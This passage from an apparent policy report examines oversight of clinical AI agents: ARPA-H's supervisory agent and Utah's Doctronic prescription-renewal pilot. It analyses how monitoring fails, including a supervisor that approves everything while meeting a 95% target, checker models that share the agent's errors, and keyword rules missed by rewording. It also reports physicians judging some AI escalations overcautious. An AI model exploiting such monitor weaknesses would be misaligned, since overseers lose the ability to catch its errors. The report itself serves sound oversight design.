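A change in measured performance also doesn't prove that the agent has deteriorated. Suppose an agent flags 100 heart failure patients for outreach. Without outreach, 30 of them would be admitted to hospital within three months. If outreach prevents 12 of those admissions, only 18 patients are admitted, and the flags seem less accurate. A clinic that responded by flagging fewer patients would undo some of the benefit. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons where possible. Where they aren't possible,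 a clinic can introduce the agent at different sites at different times and compare the sites.

### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

Since few clinics can afford thousands of manual reviews, ARPA-H is funding software to do some of the reviewing. Its ADVOCATE programme, which pays for the heart failure agents described earlier, also includes a supervisory agent to monitor them. The agency says in its solicitation, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), that it wants to move beyond having clinicians approve each output before treatment.

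The supervisory agent must assess how urgent a case is, how accurate the care agent's output is, how uncertain its reasoning is, and how risky it would be to act or not act. It then lets the action proceed or sends it to a clinician. It must also keep audit logs of everything the care agent does, watch for drift, and switch the care agent to a safe mode if its reasoning deteriorates. The agency wants the supervisory agent to work for any disease.

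ARPA-H announced six teams in September 2026 and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year.

| Team | Work |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | A heart failure agent that patients talk to, with a separate engine for clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | A heart failure agent based on its existing patient app |
| UpDoc | A heart failure agent whose proposed actions must pass rules built by clinicians |
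| Stanford University | The supervisory agent |
| Duke University | Testing across five health systems and rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres, with silent runs and randomised trials |

Stanford plans to audit outputs in three stages, each using more computing than the last. The system would filter for outliers, then screen outputs against rules, then use an auditing agent to research cases in depth and give a reason for each claim. If only suspicious outputs reach the auditing agent, it could miss a common error. For example, a care agent that applies the wrong kidney-function limit to every patient produces no outliers for the first stage to detect.

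A weak supervisor could also meet ARPA-H's targets. By the end of the second development phase, the care agent's serious error rate must be below 3%, and the supervisory agent must score above 95% on judging the care agent's accuracy. The solicitation's list of targets doesn't define that score. If it means overall accuracy, and 3% of actions are serious errors, a supervisor that approves everything would score 97%. A stricter reading would require the supervisor to catch 95% of errors and clear 95% of correct actions. Among 10,000 actions with 300 serious errors, it would then catch 285 errors, miss 15, and send 485 correct actions to clinicians.

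Neither the announcement of ADVOCATE nor ARPA-H's programme page, *ADVOCATE*, reports any results yet. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. Under the solicitation's schedule, the first study begins nine months into the programme with synthetic patients, and another begins at month 21 with human participants. Randomised trials in health systems follow. Haider Warraich, the programme's manager, told Fierce Healthcare in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that the supervisory agent would be harder to build than the care agent.

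### When one model checks another

A checking model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 actions. If the checker misses a random 10% of the errors, 20 get through. But if neither model can recognize half of the errors, the checker misses all 100 of those and 10% of the others, so 110 get through.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies in which language models grade medical text, warns about this when both models come from the same family. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Clinical errors may overlap less than forecasting errors, but a clinic shouldn't assume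 that two models give independent opinions.

ARPA-H requires its care and supervisory agents to remain technically independent. It wants them developed separately, partly to limit "AI sycophancy". However, it excludes projects that build a foundation model from scratch, and both kinds of agent will learn from the same health systems' records. The agents could therefore still share errors from similar underlying models or from the clinicians who wrote those records.

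Fixed rules are useful as a second check because they fail differently from language models. Zheng and colleagues added simple text rules to detect contradictions, missing information and warning signs, which reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, depending on the model. But in a separate test, the rules missed every warning phrase that the researchers had reworded. One rule meant to detect a numb arm also matched "pharmacy, lot number", because "pharmacy" contains "arm" and "number" contains "numb".

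A checker that almost never objects may be reviewing an excellent agent or missing the agent's errors. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework, calls for immediate review when the rejection rate is near zero, though it also expects few rejections once a system follows local procedures well. The clinic can plant known errors to test the checker, as it would to test a clinician, but these may not include the kinds that both models miss. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of the actions that both models approved, without seeing either model's reasoning. If 110 errors got past the checker, a 5% sample would contain five or six of them on average and would have less than a 1% chance of containing none.

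## Widening or withdrawing autonomy: the Utah prescription renewals

After auditing its agent, a clinic has to decide whether to expand, keep or reduce the agent's permissions. Utah wrote rules for such decisions into its agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state has since published the objections it received, the changes it made and some of the results.

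### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI system renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. The system also searches Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, for any newer ones. If the renewal fits the guidelines, it goes to her pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4.

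The agreement lists 192 drugs, among them lisinopril and amlodipine for hypertension, metformin and glipizide for diabetes, and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, leaving 190.

The list excludes controlled substances, injectables (and therefore insulin), short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of lisinopril and spironolactone, because physicians normally check potassium and kidney function in patients who take either drug. The memorandum also proposes a compulsory blood test for chlorthalidone, another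 blood pressure drug on the list.

The system must pass a case to a physician when it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back. But if the system can't match a patient to the prescription, it gives her an email address for technical support, which is little help if she is about to run out of medication.

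These rules cover uncertainty and risk, but none of them depends on how long a patient has gone without improving. The system asks whether the drug is working but doesn't require a blood pressure reading. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. A man whose systolic pressure has averaged 158 for a year could therefore renew the same inadequate dose every 90 days. The agreement does limit how many times he can renew before seeing a clinician, which is the closest the pilot comes to limiting time without improvement.

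### Three stages of review

Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds. The table gives the stages in the signed agreement.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since changed the first threshold so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can leave stage 1. The office must still approve the move. Under the original rule, prior review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them wanted cholesterol tablets.

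The new rule has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and the cardiovascular class has about 40, from statins to spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. If these classes are the groups that advance together, and 240 of the first 250 cardiovascular renewals are for statins and lisinopril, physicians will have checked only ten renewals for all the other drugs in the class. The state could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of physician-checked renewals for each of the riskier drugs.

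The agreement also lists what the company must measure but sets no scores it must reach. In stage 1, the company must measure how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The approval rate is an odd measure of success, because a safe system has to refuse some requests. Utah's newer pilots for diagnosing and treating narrow conditions, such as Nolla Health's acne service, have stricter terms. According to the state's FAQ, they can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", the cases its rules forbid it to handle.

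### The first nine months

After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

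The five-month results gave the first detailed figures. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the rest overcautious. For every 1,000 cases, that gives:

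| | Physician: renewal was fine | Physician: more was needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

Physicians thought 258 of these cases needed more than a routine renewal, but the AI had recommended renewing 65 of them. By their judgment, it missed about a quarter of such cases, even though they agreed with 91% of its recommendations. Some of the 65 may have proved safe to renew once the laboratory result arrived. In stage 1 a physician could ask for that result before the prescription went out, but in stage 2 the patient may already have the tablets.

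The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the figures. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company says its results show 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern.

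Nonalgorithmic doesn't explain what happened to the other 1,700 or more requests. The AI completed at most 26% of requests, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the five-month results. Either it became far more cautious over the summer or the two percentages have different denominators. The second seems more likely, since many requests may never reach a recommendation. Some people will ask for a drug that isn't on the list, fail the identity check or give up. Others go to a physician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system refused to refill its reporter's normally eligible prescription and transferred the reporter to a video call. The reporter then declined the prescription, having refilled it recently.

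If physicians handled most of the 1,700 requests, patients got their tablets but the pilot saved little clinician time. If the patients gave up, some may have gone without treatment. The agreement requires Doctronic to report every month how many requests its system accepted and denied, and how many of each a physician reviewed, so the state should be able to publish a full breakdown.

The low volume also makes the staged plan slow. With under 600 completed renewals in nine months, the service averages at most 67 a month. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold and they are spread evenly across the nine classes, taking every class through stage 1 would require 2,250 renewals, which would take nearly three years at that rate. According to the FAQ, a pilot can last at most three years, including extensions. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any continuation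 needed a new decision from the office. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

### What 97% agreement leaves open

In the five-month data, physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the system lacked a test result showing declining kidney function, the physician checking its work probably lacked it too, and the two would agree on a renewal that was wrong. Nonalgorithmic describes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who write that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that its rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't have.

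The reviewers in the early data were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If those physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they decided, automation bias could have raised the agreement rate further. The state has begun an independent review that, according to Nonalgorithmic, relies on ten volunteer clinicians. Their findings will be more informative if the clinicians work from each patient's full record and don't know what the AI recommended.

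Even an independent physician's agreement doesn't show that patients are doing well. Two physicians may both approve another 90 days of 10 mg of lisinopril for a woman whose systolic blood pressure has averaged 146 for months. They are right that she shouldn't stop the drug, but she also needs a higher dose, which the system isn't allowed to prescribe. A pilot could therefore have perfect agreement while blood pressure stays uncontrolled in every patient like her.

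The absence of adverse events is weak evidence too. Doctronic must report the harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who faints at home or goes to a hospital may never tell the company. Even with complete reporting, no events in 600 renewals would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. Physicians were also still reviewing every refill order when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) appeared in July, so at least until then, the record reflects the AI and a physician together and can't show how the AI would have done alone.

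Doctronic has also cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. The cases were urgent care telehealth visits, where clinicians usually have to decide what to do about a new complaint. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them. The company's two founders co-wrote the study.

### The case for access and the case against

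The state's argument starts with people who run out of tablets because they can't get an appointment. The office's *Policy Memorandum* cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI renewal takes minutes.

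The office also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics assume. A covering physician may work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent results. Utah pharmacists can already refill many drugs in an emergency, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring Doctronic to have the full health record would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

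That comparison is fair within a limit that the office itself identifies. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, but an AI working by text has neither advantage. A patient's history matters most in chronic disease, because the right dose depends on how her kidneys, blood pressure and other conditions have changed. The office concedes that the pilot operates in this setting, where missing information has the most serious consequences.

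It nevertheless rejected a rule requiring patients to either share their health record or have a free telehealth appointment. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage both and record why any patient refuses. One of its reasons was access for people without a regular physician. But those people could have met the requirement by accepting the appointment, so the rule would have shut out far fewer than 22.1% of adults. Its other main reason was that the list already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most, which is doubtful because the list includes spironolactone.

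In a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh point out that patients also miss doses because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens or a poor understanding of their treatment, according to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Automatic renewal solves none of these problems. It should help most when the renewal itself is the only obstacle, and the pilot hasn't yet measured how often that happens.

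The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter dated 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had approved it. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot because a renewal is also a time to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when renewing a prescription, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it.

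The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician reviewed every refill decision, so the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. This answers the concern about the present stage but gives no reason to think that stage 2, which the board feared, would be safe.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, called the pilot a slippery slope and asked whether diagnostic tests would come next, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Utah went further within months, letting Nolla's app diagnose acne and write first prescriptions. The expansion may still be safe, since acne creams carry less risk than many of the drugs Doctronic already renews. But people weighing a first pilot should expect others to follow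 before its results are complete.

The board's protest had some effect. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Is the software a device, and may it prescribe?

In the US, the federal government regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions could fall under either system. ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of medical practice and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

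FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support does little to help Doctronic avoid the device rules, because the exclusion from those rules covers only software that advises a health professional. Doctronic could try to argue that stage 1 fits, because a physician approves each renewal. From stage 2, the system sends the prescription before any physician has looked at it, so it isn't supporting a professional's decision. Software outside the exclusion is a device only if it meets the legal definition, but Doctronic would need a different argument to show that its system doesn't meet it.

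Gerke says that if the system is a device, FDA would typically have to authorise it before it reaches the market, even for a pilot. She says it doesn't appear to have been through that review. The makers of the insulin products UpDoc and MODI did obtain clearance. FDA has taken no action against Doctronic and told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A former FDA chief counsel said the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might still decide that the company needs authorisation.

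Separately, federal law may not allow software to prescribe. The federal statute on refills requires a prescriber's authorisation, meaning that of a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a licensed human. On that reading, Utah can promise not to enforce its own licensing law but can't make the refill lawful under federal law. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that its sponsors also think current law doesn't.

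Utah replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician authorises every refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. The order carries that physician's name. The dispute is therefore over whether approving a protocol in advance counts as authorising each prescription issued under it. This is the boundary between Liu and Liu's levels A2 and A3. Nurses and pharmacists already follow protocols, which helps Utah's case, but under those protocols a licensed person still handles each patient.

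The EU's AI Act will instead require makers of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in many medical devices, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help that person guard against automation bias. These duties don't apply yet, and they don't generally require a person to approve each decision. Each member state's law determines who may prescribe.

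### Who pays for a wrong renewal

When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient can sue her and complain to the board that licenses her. Doctronic's agreement preserves the patient's right to sue, and according to the FAQ, every company in the programme must carry malpractice cover for AI errors or insure itself. But the name on the prescription provides less accountability than it appears to, because the state has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if she relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

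In May, the office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Yet the *JAMA Internal Medicine* critique, published at the end of August, still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration.

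A patient may also find it hard to prove what went wrong, because the agreement exempts the system from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to her. The company must log each decision for review, and the state can inspect the log, but it isn't a record that the patient can take to a lawyer or her next physician.

Courts haven't worked out how to divide responsibility among the company, the named physician and the pharmacy, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet," Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Until they do, a clinic that uses such a service should settle in its contract who pays for an error and who must tell the patient.

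### When to widen, pause or withdraw

Utah has already withdrawn autonomy once, by removing flecainide. In its May memorandum, the office proposed this after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about the drug, and it didn't wait for an injury. For other risky drugs it proposed conditions instead:

| Drug | Proposed conditions |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a physician. A first refill of only 30 days, a physician's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file |
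| Prednisone, a steroid, for long-term use | A physician's visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90 |

This is a better model than a single threshold for a whole group, because the conditions follow from how each drug can do harm. A clinic could write similar conditions for any action it delegates.

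Good results with one action also don't justify giving the agent more autonomy over another. If physicians agree with 2,000 renewals of lisinopril, the clinic has learned almost nothing about whether the agent can be trusted to raise the dose. The agent should start under prior approval for dose increases, and return to prior approval when the vendor changes the model. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly alters an AI tool after a buyer has accepted it, without the scrutiny the tool first received.

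Hypertension is a good disease for testing the wider autonomy that PHTI favours, because home readings can show within weeks whether patients are doing better. A clinic can make each increase in autonomy conditional on blood pressure control as well as agreement between the AI and physicians. The proposed criteria below draw on the Utah rules and the weaknesses in Utah's early evidence. No clinic has tested them as a set.

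| What the clinic measures | Widen if | Pause if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Blinded reviewers with the full record find fewer than a limit set in advance | The agent misses one hard stop | Misses continue after a correction |
| Serious harm | Follow-up that includes other hospitals finds none linked to the agent, in a large enough sample | One event may be linked to it | A review finds that the agent caused it and the clinic can't prevent a repeat |
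| Blood pressure control | Patients do at least as well as similar patients without the agent | More patients stall | A fair comparison shows that they do worse |
| Information | The agent can see every result the action depends on | A data source fails or the model changes | The clinic can't get the information reliably |
| Physician cover | Physicians answer escalations on time | The queue passes its deadline | The clinic can't staff it |

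A pause should need much less evidence than a withdrawal, since it is temporary and patients may be harmed while the clinic waits for proof. Utah's newer acne and physical therapy pilots work this way. A company must report a critical failure or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report triggers a return to full physician review before anyone has established the cause. A pause can also cover only some drugs. If the agent misreads kidney results, the clinic can stop its metformin renewals and let it keep renewing allergy tablets.

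The company shouldn't make these decisions alone, because it has a financial interest in wider autonomy. Doctronic earns $4 from each renewal, whereas a patient the AI refuses can get a free video consultation, which takes up a physician's time. These prices suggest that the company gains by escalating less, although the state says its agreements leave companies no such incentive. In Utah, the AI office and the licensing division must both approve a move to the next stage. The office must foster innovation as well as protect the public, so the licensing board's involvement and the new outside evaluators are useful checks.

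A return to full review also requires enough physicians to do it. Suppose a service renews 5,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them, at three minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. If a serious error forces the service back to prior approval of every renewal, physicians would need 250 hours a month, and patients would start to run out of tablets while the company looked for reviewers. Officials would then be under pressure to end full review early. A regulator can avoid this by capping renewals at the number the company's physicians could review if they had to check every one.
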